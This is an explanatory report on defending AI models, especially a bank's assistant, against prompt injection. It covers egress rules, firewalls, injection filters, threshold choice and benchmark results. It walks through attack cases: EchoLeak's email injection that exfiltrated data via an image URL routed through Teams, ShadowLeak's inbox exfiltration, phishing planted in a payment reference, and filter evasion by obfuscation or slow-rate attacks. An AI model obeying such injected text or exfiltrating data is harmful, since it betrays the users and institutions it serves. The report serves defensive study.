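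Rate limits can make a defence against injection look better than it is. One of Maiorano's targets had no phrase rules, only a fixed choice of model and limits on answer length and requests per second. When attacks arrived in rapid bursts, at least 98% of them failed. When he sent 60 attacks slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, the target blocked none. A bank that runs an automated security test at full speed could therefore overestimate its protection, since an attacker who needs only one successful message can easily stay under the limit.

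The assistant also has web pages, databases and server software that ordinary web attacks can exploit. AWS notes that applications that log prompts may be open to SQL injection if their developers do not handle the text safely. The WAF's usual signatures do apply to these attacks.

Outbound rules come closest to limiting prompt injection. A network firewall can restrict which servers a machine contacts, a technique called egress filtering. The assistant's server may need to reach only the model provider, the bank's databases and a few other services, so a short list of approved destinations is practical. If injected text led an agent to send account data from that server to an unapproved website, the firewall could block the connection without interpreting the text. AWS recommends egress filtering for cases where an attacker has compromised the application and tries to make it contact a machine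 the attacker controls.

The firewall would not block a transfer to the attacker's account, because the agent would request it through the bank's own payment system. It also would not stop a phishing message like the one in Blue41's test, which reached the customer as a normal reply from the assistant. If she followed a link in such a message, her phone would connect to the attacker's site over her own network, where the bank has no firewall.

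### EchoLeak and approved destinations

Data can also leave through a service on the approved list. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

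The attacker sent an employee an email containing an indirect injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material. The injected text made the model put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, and that request carried the information out without anyone clicking on anything.

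Microsoft had several safeguards against this, including a classifier for injected text and a filter that removed outside links. It also used a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images from. The policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on a user's behalf. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

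The browser enforces a content security policy and a network firewall enforces an egress rule, but both can decide what to allow by checking a list of approved domains. A company that uses Teams would have approved it in its firewall too. The connection from Teams to the attacker would have started in Microsoft's data centre, where the company's firewall could not inspect it. A firewall that decrypted outgoing traffic could in principle have found the stolen data in the address, but it would have needed a rule for that Teams function or for the data itself. Ravia states that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim also developed a product to detect such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

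According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before it became public in June. GCVE (2025), a public database that includes data from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and agreed that the attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data. The record lists no known exploitation, so EchoLeak shows only what researchers could do with a widely used product.

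Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, counted similar earlier flaws in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A bank's assistant normally has the first two, so controlling outgoing data is important, even though a list of domains cannot fully control it.

Sometimes the outgoing request starts at the model provider. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to search the inbox and visit a web address containing the data it found. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the records of an employer's security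 software. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August 2025, and the paper notes that ShadowLeak was not evidence of attacks on real victims. If a bank lets its provider's tools browse the web, its own egress rules would not cover those requests.

### The Generative Application Firewall

Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* that language-model applications need a new kind of firewall. They compare the present with the early years of web applications, when network firewalls allowed attacks that arrived in valid web requests, and companies added web application firewalls (WAFs) in response. Prompt injection now arrives in natural language that WAFs allow. The paper acknowledges that companies already have prompt filters, data masking and other safeguards for models, but argues that these are too fragmented and that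 a single control should coordinate them.

The proposed firewall has five layers:

| Layer | What it checks | Closest existing control |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Addresses and the number of requests | Network firewall and rate limits |
| Access | Who the user is, and which tools the user or agent may use | Login and permission systems |
| Syntactic | The format of text and tool calls, including code and unusual encodings | WAF |
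| Semantic | The meaning of a single message | Interaction-layer filter |
| Context | The meaning of a conversation and how it develops | Interaction-layer filter that keeps earlier messages |

The fraudster's message would pass the first three layers unless the access layer prevented the assistant from reading other customers' accounts. The semantic layer might recognise what he is asking for. If he spread the request over several innocent-looking messages, the context layer would have to connect them. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues consider the context layer the hardest to build and expect that it will often need another language model. Besides blocking a message, their firewall could remove part of an answer, redirect the user to a safe reply or alert staff.

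All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, which sells security products for language models, and the paper reports no measurements. It proposes rating firewalls from one to five stars, with one star for each layer covered. A firewall could earn its fourth star by covering the semantic layer without reaching any stated recall or false-positive rate, although the authors recommend that firms test and report both.

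The provider documentation supports the paper's main claim, that WAF signatures describe code and not the meaning of a request, but the paper draws some other contrasts too sharply. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues write that WAFs evaluate each request in isolation, but a WAF that limits request rates has to count earlier requests, though it does not follow the conversation. They also write that streaming connections, which many chat applications use, are outside a WAF's scope. AWS confirms that its rules for inspecting the body do not work for gRPC, a streaming protocol, but its other rules still apply.

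Cloudflare, Akamai and F5, all established firewall vendors, now also sell tools that inspect prompts for meaning, either inside or alongside their firewalls. AWS announced in June 2026 that its gateway for agents can check calls to tools and models for prompt injection (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*). Customers can also put an ordinary WAF in front of that gateway. A request could therefore pass the WAF's signature rules and fail the gateway's injection check within AWS's service, because the two inspect different things.

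The firewall's position still matters. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues allow for placing it either in front of the application or between the application and the model provider. In front, it would inspect the customer's harmless question and the assistant's reply, but not J. Patel's payment reference, which enters the context behind the firewall. Between the application and the provider, it could inspect the payment reference before it reaches the model. A bank that buys prompt inspection for its WAF should therefore ask whether the product covers its own server's calls to the model or only customer traffic.

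## How a filter in front of the model decides

Suppose the bank puts a filter between its own server and the model provider, so J. Patel's payment reference must pass through it to reach the model. The filter collects the text, normalises it, splits it if it is long, scores each piece and compares the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, it passes the text on, redacts part of it, blocks it or alerts staff.

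If s(x) is the score of a text x and t is the threshold, the rule is

block x if s(x) ≥ t

Products differ mainly in which texts they collect, how they compute s(x), and who chooses t.

### Where the filter collects its text

A bank can place a filter at four points, and each receives different text:

| Position | User input | Retrieved data | Tool calls | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge, in front of the bank's server | Yes | No, apart from files the customer uploads | No | Only if the product checks responses |
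| Bank's gateway to the model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's service, next to the model | Yes | Yes, though some products check only marked parts | In some products | Yes |
| Inside the bank's application | Yes | Yes, one item at a time | Yes | Yes |

A filter is easiest to add at the network edge because the application doesn't have to change. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe Cloudflare's product and say that a filter at the edge works with any model. But an edge filter does not receive the payment references and emails that the server fetches after the user's prompt has passed through.

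A gateway is software that routes all the bank's calls to model providers. It receives the whole context, including J. Patel's text, and the model's replies, including any requests to use a tool. But it may not receive reliable labels showing who wrote each part, and some attacks look very much like legitimate instructions. In an example from AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the system prompt tells a model it is a polite banking assistant, and a user tells it that it is a chemistry expert. Both sentences assign the model a role, so a filter that scored the whole context might flag the developer's own instructions. AWS has the developer tag the user's text, and its filter checks only the tagged part. Filters in the provider's service face the same difficulty.

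Code inside the application has the best information about where text came from. For example, the function that fetches a payment reference can label it as written by a stranger before passing it to the filter. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's inputs by how far developers usually trust them: system and user prompts are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data fall in between. A lender would need to change that scheme, since a loan applicant is a user with a motive to cheat. Developers who filter inside the application must also call the filter at every point where text enters, and if they forget one call, that text goes unchecked.

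FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering* recommends filtering wherever information crosses a boundary. It also notes that checks on data before it enters a retrieval database can be slower and more complex, because no customer is waiting. A bank could check an archive of old emails overnight, but it would need a faster check for a payment that has just arrived.

### Normalising the text

An attacker can disguise a sentence from the filter by replacing letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, inserting invisible characters, or encoding the whole text. A large model may still recover the meaning when a simple filter cannot. Normalising reverses some of these changes by converting look-alike characters to standard ones, removing invisible ones and decoding common encodings.

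In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested three open-source filters, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, against prompt leak attacks, which try to make a model reveal its system prompt. Their techniques included letter substitution.

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Google's commercial filter does not decode Base64 (a common way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols), hexadecimal or URL encoding. Microsoft's filter looks for attempts to get around a system's rules with encodings and ciphers, which Microsoft lists as a type of attack.

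Normalising can also damage harmless text. Changing digits back into letters would garble an amount or an account number. The filter can avoid this by scoring a normalised copy and forwarding the original.

### Splitting long documents

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a free classifier released in 2025, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. By Google's rule of thumb of four characters per token, that is about 2,000 characters, or less than a page. A payment reference fits within the limit, but a loan applicant's bank statements do not. If the software cut the document off at the limit, the classifier would not receive an instruction hidden on page five. Meta recommends splitting long inputs and scanning every piece.

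A clean cut could divide an injected instruction into two harmless-looking halves, so the pieces should overlap. For a document of N tokens, a limit of w and an overlap of o, the number of pieces is

k = (N − o) / (w − o), rounded up

A 60,000-character set of statements has about 15,000 tokens. Splitting it into pieces of up to 512 tokens, with an overlap of 64 tokens, produces 34 pieces. Any instruction of up to 64 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece, but an instruction spread over several pages would still be split up.

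The filter usually gives the document the score of its worst piece:

s(x) = max(s(x₁), s(x₂), …, s(xₖ))

More pieces mean more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless piece had a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless document of 34 pieces would be 1 − 0.99³⁴, or about 29%. The true figure would probably be lower because pieces of one document resemble each other, but a threshold that works for chat messages may still flag far too many bank statements.

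Larger limits reduce this problem. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives limits of 10,000 characters for a prompt and 10,000 in total for up to five documents. Text over the limit can produce an error, so gateways for this service split long text automatically. TrueFoundry sends at most 9,500 characters at a time, so the statements would need seven requests. Another gateway, AISIX, checks the pieces one after another with no overall deadline, according to its guide, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. A very long document could therefore keep a customer waiting.

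Google's filter would check the statements without splitting them. In November 2026, Google Cloud listed a limit of 65,536 tokens for its injection check. If a text is longer than that and the filter finds no attack, it reports that it skipped the check. An application that stops only when the filter reports a match would let that text through.

### Rules and similarity to stored attacks

Word and pattern rules are the simplest scoring method. The filter searches for phrases typical of injections, then either assigns a score of 0 or 1 or adds up points as a WAF does. It needs only the text and uses very little computing power. It tends to miss rewordings, as in Maiorano's test. It can also flag harmless messages that contain a listed phrase, such as a complaint that the bank ignored a customer's previous instructions. FINOS considers fixed rules suitable for things with a known form, such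 as email addresses, internet domains and company names, but not for prompt injection.

A filter can check each reply for a canary word, a random string that the developer puts in the system prompt. If the word appears, the model has probably leaked its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi found that the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff did not detect prompt leaks effectively, and they proposed improvements. Even a well-designed canary check would not catch a phishing message that contains none of the system prompt.

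Filters that compare a text with stored attacks can catch some rewordings. An embedding model, a small model that represents the meaning of text as numbers, turns each known attack into a list of numbers called a vector. It does the same for the new text. The filter then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

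Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a stored attack has the vector (4, 3). A reworded version with the vector (3, 4) gets a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A question about mortgage rates with the vector (4, −3) gets (16 − 9) / (5 × 5) = 0.28. The score s(x) is the highest similarity to any stored attack.

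Comparing a prompt with stored attacks takes one run of the embedding model and a search of the stored vectors. The bank can add a new attack to the collection within minutes, without retraining. But the method detects only attacks that resemble a stored one, and an injection written to look like transaction data may be closer to thousands of real transactions than to any stored attack. The score also depends on a prompt's subject, not just its purpose, so a prompt may score high when a customer pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam.

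### A small trained classifier

Developers train a classifier on many texts that people or other models have labelled as harmless or as attacks. One such classifier, Prompt Guard 2, has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, small enough for a bank to run on its own servers. FINOS lists a similar open-source classifier. Both are built on DeBERTa, a family of compact language models from Microsoft.

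The classifier takes the text and computes two numbers, m for "malicious" and b for "benign". A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ)

If m is 2 and b is 0, the score is 0.88. The classifier processes the text in one pass and does not generate an answer token by token, so it needs far less computation than a large language model.

A filter that learns from examples can recognise attacks that share no phrase with a known one, but its errors depend on those examples. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit, known techniques, such as text that openly tries to override a model's instructions. A polite request for a payment to a new account uses no such technique, so it may well get a low score. The filter may also give a high score to harmless text that resembles the attacks in its training data.

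Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* states that Microsoft trained and tested its models on eight languages, and that quality may vary in others. A bank with many Polish- or Arabic-speaking customers would have to test the filter in those languages itself.

### A second language model as judge

A bank can also have a second language model decide whether the text is an attack. This model may return a label or a number from 0 to 1. The bank can also give it the system prompt, the customer's question and earlier messages, which helps it catch text that is harmful only in context, such as a payment reference that contains a request to log in again.

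FINOS warns that this approach takes considerable computation because every customer query needs at least one additional model run. Wang and colleagues also count the extra computation as a drawback.

The judge model is itself open to prompt injection, so the attacker's text can influence its verdict. Gakh and Bahsi found a similar weakness in Rebuff, where an attack could evade the judge model, and proposed a fix. The verdict may also vary between runs, which makes false alarms harder to reproduce.

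Some filters use a model trained only to judge text. Radwan and Deschamps describe how Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and names a category such as hate or self-harm. The model is large for a filter, so Cloudflare runs its checks in parallel and uses only the results that arrive within two seconds. Their account predates Cloudflare's injection detection, but with any such deadline, a slow check may leave the text unexamined.

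### Comparing the text with the user's task

A filter can compare what a text would make the model do with what the user asked for, rather than estimate whether the text resembles an attack. The customer asked to see her transactions. J. Patel's reference would make the model write a message telling her to log in again, which is unrelated to her request, so the filter gives it a high score. This check can catch an attack that contains no suspicious wording.

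The filter needs the user's question as well as the retrieved text or the agent's proposed tool call. Microsoft announced a check of this type in 2025. ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry* describes it as assessing whether an agent's behaviour fits its assigned task. The comparison usually requires another language model, so it costs about as much to run as a judge, and an agent that makes ten tool calls needs ten checks.

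This method has trouble when the user's request leaves details to be filled in from the data. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, so the amount and account number have to come from the invoice. If a fraudster has changed the account number, the payment still matches her request. A stricter filter might stop the fraud by rejecting any account number she did not type, but it would also block payment of the genuine invoice.

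Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They argue that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing information from the agent's surroundings, which the benchmark tasks rarely require. The researchers built a benchmark of tasks that do require it and tested eight defences. None provided strong protection while keeping the agent useful and delays short.

### Choosing the threshold

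Three invented scores show what happens when the bank moves t:

| Text | Score | t = 0.70 | t = 0.60 | t = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's crude direct injection | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Customer's complaint that the bank ignored her instructions | 0.62 | Passed | Blocked (false alarm) | Blocked (false alarm) |
| J. Patel's reference, worded like an ordinary transaction | 0.55 | Passed (missed attack) | Passed (missed attack) | Blocked |

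At a threshold of 0.70, the filter misses J. Patel's attack but lets the complaint through. At 0.50, it catches both attacks but also blocks the complaint. A threshold of 0.60 is the worst choice because it makes both errors. No threshold sorts all three texts correctly, because the complaint scores higher than Patel's attack. Only a scoring method that ranks both attacks above the complaint can fix this.

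If the score were the true probability that a text is an attack, the bank could calculate t from its costs. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing a text with probability p costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs £1 and a missed attack costs £199, the threshold t would be 0.005, provided the classifier's scores were true probabilities. They rarely are, partly because attacks may be far more common in the classifier's training data than in the bank's traffic. The bank therefore has to choose t by testing on its own messages.

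Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* advises customers to first log flagged prompts without blocking them, then adjust the threshold after reading the log, and only then start blocking. Google gives similar advice. This method works well for finding false alarms but is much less helpful for finding missed attacks, because those do not appear in a log of flagged prompts.

The settings are also easy to misread. Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, and a low score means a likely attack, so its rule blocks prompts that score below the threshold. A developer who copied "block if s(x) ≥ t" into Cloudflare would block harmless prompts and let attacks through. "High" means the most filtering at AWS but the least at Google, where the filter then flags only text it rates as very likely to be an attack. Google suggests that its most sensitive setting may suit injection detection where a missed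 attack would be critical, but recommends starting at the medium setting, or at "High" for its Gemini Enterprise product.

Customers can combine the score with other signals. One of Cloudflare's sample rules blocks a prompt only if it looks like an injection and seems to come from a bot. That should reduce false alarms, but a fraudster who types the prompt by hand would get past it.

### Passing, redacting, blocking and alerting

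When the filter blocks a message typed into the chat box, the customer sees a standard refusal and can rephrase her question. Blocking works less well for retrieved data. If the filter blocked the whole request whenever one payment reference scored above t, anyone could disable a customer's assistant by sending her a cent with a crude injection in the reference. If the filter redacted only that reference, the assistant could still list the transactions, but the bank would have to tell her that it had removed something, or she might think the gap was an error.

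All four cloud products can also record a detection without acting on it. This is useful when a bank is testing a new filter, or when its staff can review a flagged loan application before the bank decides, but it does not stop an answer that reaches the customer a second later.

Checking answers conflicts with streaming, in which an app shows the answer word by word as the model produces it. FINOS explains that a filter normally needs the complete answer. The bank can make the customer wait for the complete answer, or show the text immediately and delete it if the filter finds a problem. With the second option, the customer may read a phishing message or tap its link before the bank deletes it.

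A filter's verdict also has no effect unless software enforces it. Google states that even when its filter is in blocking mode, the service or application that called it is responsible for stopping the text.

### Filters from Microsoft, AWS, Google and Cloudflare

The four products below all look for prompt injection, but they differ in what they receive and in how much the bank's developers must do:

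| Product | What it inspects for injection | Who sets the threshold | Must the developer mark retrieved documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | User prompts and documents; for agents, also tool results (preview) | Microsoft; the customer chooses whether to block or only record | Yes in the older Foundry portal; the separate API takes documents apart from the prompt |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Text that the developer selects, which AWS describes as user prompts | The customer, from four levels including "None" | With one way of calling the model, the developer must tag all text to be checked; with another, a setting selects it |
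| Google Model Armor | Prompts, answers, images and common document formats | The customer, from three levels | The documentation describes no marking |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps, formerly Firewall for AI | Prompts in requests sent to the application | The customer, at any score | No, but records fetched behind the filter never reach it |

Microsoft checks separately for attacks by users (direct injection) and attacks in documents (indirect injection), which depends on developers labeling text correctly. According to Microsoft, in the older portal the check for user attacks scans the latest user message, and the check for indirect attacks scans text that the developer has wrapped in document tags. Both checks would probably miss transactions that a developer pasted into the system prompt without tags. For agents, Microsoft can also check tool calls and tool results, but both features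 are still in preview.

Microsoft documents no setting for the Prompt Shields threshold. A bank that gets too many false alarms can record flagged inputs instead of blocking them, or exempt sources it trusts, but it cannot raise the threshold slightly. Microsoft cautions that the service may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and tells developers to add other checks.

It also offers spotlighting, an optional feature that rewrites documents in Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. Spotlighting helps the model itself resist injection and is separate from the filter's score. The encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push large ones over the input limit. A bank that combined spotlighting with Google's filter would have to run the filter first, because it does not decode Base64.

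The most serious mistake with AWS is to call a model through InvokeModel, one of its two main interfaces, without tagging anything, because the filter then does not check for prompt attacks at all. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that the other interface, Converse, uses a configuration field instead. AWS defines prompt injection as something a user types, and its examples are all user messages. A developer could also select J. Patel's reference for checking, but the bank should test how well the filter handles it.

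AWS sells two versions of the filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) says the newer Standard tier detects variations better, supports more languages and distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection. To use it, customers must let AWS process the text in other regions, within a set of destinations they choose. A bank with rules on where customer data may go would need to check those destinations first.

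Model Armor accepts PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and plain text files. It skips files over 4 MB and does not screen images embedded in a document, so an instruction inside a scanned payslip in a PDF could go unchecked. It scores each prompt and answer separately and keeps no record of the conversation, so if an attacker spread a request over several messages, it would check each message without reference to the others.

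Cloudflare says its product runs in a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests before the bank's own server does. The product is part of Cloudflare's web application firewall, and injection scoring costs extra. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the software recognises the message formats of the main model providers and otherwise scans the entire request body. Developers have little to set up, but they need to plan for requests without a score. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* specifies that these requests receive the value 100, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 would let them all through.

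## Detection and false-alarm rates on fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks, usually mixed with harmless texts, that nobody changes in response to the filter. The tester runs every text through the filter and counts the attacks it misses and any harmless texts it flags. An attacker who learns what a filter blocks will try something else, so the detection rate on a fixed test set is closer to an upper limit than to the rate a bank should expect in service.

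### A classifier trained on financial text

*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a small classifier trained on 76,204 texts, many of them about finance. Like Prompt Guard 2, it is built on DeBERTa. It assigns one of 22 labels: one for harmless text, nine for types of injection and jailbreak, one for other harmful content, and eleven for financial subjects such as cards, transfers, mortgages and insurance.

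The financial labels should keep ordinary banking questions from counting as attacks. For example, a question about resetting an online banking password gets the general banking label, and the filter passes it. Addagada's earlier scoring rule counted every label except "harmless" as an attack, and correcting it cut false positives by 24% on average. However, some of the eleven labels cover fraud and extortion, and the corrected rule also passes texts with those labels. A bank would need separate rules for them.

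Addagada compared Semalith with Llama Guard 3, Meta's much larger safety model:

| Test set | Texts | Contents | Semalith v1.4 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 1,501 | Direct injections | 99.5% recall | 8.4% recall |
| Gandalf | 1,000 | Attempts to extract a password | 97.0% recall | 26.3% recall |
| Mosscap level 6 | 3,000 | Attacks on a defended model | 89.4% recall | 5.6% recall |
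| Mosscap level 8 | 3,000 | Attacks on a better defended model | 79.8% recall | 8.5% recall |
| HarmBench contextual | 94 | Harmful requests that follow a long passage | 18.1% recall | 55.3% recall |
| AgentHarm, harmless part | 208 | Harmless requests to agents | 0.0% false positives | 6.3% false positives |
| BeaverTails, harmless part | 532 | Harmless conversational text | 44.6% false positives | Not reported |

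Addagada developed and tested the model and releases its weights only on request under an enterprise licence, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures. Llama Guard 3 is also a weak baseline in the first four rows, because Meta built it to recognise harmful content in general, not injections.

Prompt Guard 2 would be a fairer comparison because it is a dedicated injection filter. It caught more of the Mosscap attacks than an earlier version of Semalith did, but Addagada discounts this because it also flagged 96% of the 208 harmless agent requests. However, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false-positive rates of 0.6% or less for the same filter, both on ordinary text and on data from simulated agents. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, recorded no false alarms. These studies used different texts from Addagada's, but the gap is so large that the 96%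 may well come from the way Addagada ran the model.

Semalith's false-positive rate ranges from zero to 44.6%, depending on which set of harmless texts is used. Neither set consists of messages to a bank, and Addagada's main results include no false-positive rate for such messages. The high rate on BeaverTails is partly a result of training that improved recall. When Addagada added nearly 14,000 attacks and other harmful texts to the training data, recall on the three Mosscap levels rose from 47–58% to 79–91%, while false positives on BeaverTails rose from 35.0% to 47.4%.

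The zero false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It comes from only 208 harmless agent requests, so the 95% confidence interval reaches up to 1.8%. Some of these requests also appeared in the training data, a problem known as leakage. Addagada found 169 matches and reports them as 0.22% contamination, which is their share of the 76,204 training texts. If each match involved a different request, 81% of the test requests were in the training data. Leakage may still explain little of the result, because the previous version raised only one false alarm on the same requests, probably before the matching texts were added to the training data.

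The most relevant row for J. Patel's payment reference is HarmBench contextual, where Semalith caught 17 of 94 attacks. Addagada explains that the classifier classifies the text as a whole, so a long harmless passage outweighs the harmful request after it. Semalith also processes only English text, up to 256 tokens at a time.

### One classifier with very different results

Gakh and Bahsi compared LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff on 11,000 prompt leak attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. They wrote the attacks in eleven styles and kept only those that worked against a document assistant they had built.

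| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |

Vigil raises an alarm when a phrase rule or canary check flags a text, or when its trained classifier and its comparison with stored attacks both do. Requiring those two to agree prevents false alarms but misses attacks that only one of them caught. The results somewhat overstate the filters' performance, because Gakh and Bahsi chose some thresholds using the test data and scored Rebuff with their own improvements. The test also had eleven attacks for every harmless prompt, so a filter that flagged everything would have had 92% precision.

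Phrase rules alone did much worse. Vigil's caught 24.8% of the attacks and Rebuff's caught 33%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar limit for a filter called prompt-shield, with pattern matching catching at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections on three outside collections totalling 8,276 cases.

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same trained classifier from Protect AI. In Vigil, with the threshold raised to 0.999, it caught 96.8% of the prompt leaks with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. When Liu tested the classifier on other material, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 0.5% of attacks.

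Liu used the data that tools return to an agent in two simulations: AgentDojo, which includes banking tasks, and τ-bench, which imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and counted any changed result as an attack.

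The table lists six of the fifteen filters to show how much the results varied. The false-positive rates are at each filter's default threshold. For recall, Liu adjusted the threshold until the filter flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test. The last column covers BIPIA, an older collection of attacks placed in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Filter | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
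|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The false-positive columns rest on 339 harmless results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. The recall columns rest on 432, 584 and 2,435 attacks.

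Filters' rankings by recall on one test poorly predicted their rankings on another. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent simulations. Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the simulations, so a filter that raises many false alarms on one agent's data will probably do the same on another's.

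False alarms also add up within a task, because a task can need several results. Protect AI's classifier flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results, which would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

### Leaked tests and unfamiliar data

Practitioners had already seen PIGuard score well on BIPIA. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested open-source filters on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded, in Liu's summary, that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. The test's harmless examples came from a different collection, WildGuardMix, so a filter could have scored well partly by telling the two collections apart.

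Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. Liu's 95.1% figure covers only attacks from the test half, none of which were in PIGuard's training data. This meets the usual standard for a clean test, but PIGuard had still trained on similar material, because the attacks in both halves were produced in the same way and put into the same kinds of document.

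A second overlap let Liu separate the effect of an attack's wording from that of the surrounding text. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording did not improve detection when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both simulations, although Liu found no overlap with either in its training data. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool results.

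A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Wang, Zhang and Gu tested DataSentinel, another trained detector. It made no errors on its own benchmark but missed 67% of attacks on a broader benchmark they had built and 49% on AgentDojo. They also fine-tuned a classifier until it made no errors on their original data. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept the same task structure, it missed 85 of 100.

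A stricter test is to train a classifier on every available collection of texts except one, then score it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 collections and found lower scores than when training and test texts came from the same collections. It also tested existing filters on 105,000 texts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%.

A lender can run a similar test on its own data by planting known attacks in copies of real payslips, statements and claim forms, then comparing the filter's scores for the copies with its scores for the originals. The attacks would still be fixed, but the text around them would be the kind the filter processes every day.

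### Language models as judges

A general language model needs no special training to act as a filter, so it may cope better with unfamiliar text. Wang, Zhang and Gu's filter, PromptSleuth, uses a model to summarise each task in the system prompt and the user's text in a few words. The model then marks each pair of tasks as related or unrelated. If the system prompt is about managing email and the user's text also asks for a secret key, the request for the key is unrelated to any other task, so the filter reports an injection.

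The researchers compared it with PromptArmor, which also relies on a language model:

| Filter | DataSentinel's benchmark | PromptSleuth's benchmark | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 96.3% recall, 0.7% false positives | 91.8% recall, 9.3% false positives | 88.3% recall, 3.6% false positives |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 100%, 0.0% | 99.9%, 14.5% | 94.7%, 2.9% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 100%, 0.0% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 96.6%, 2.4% |

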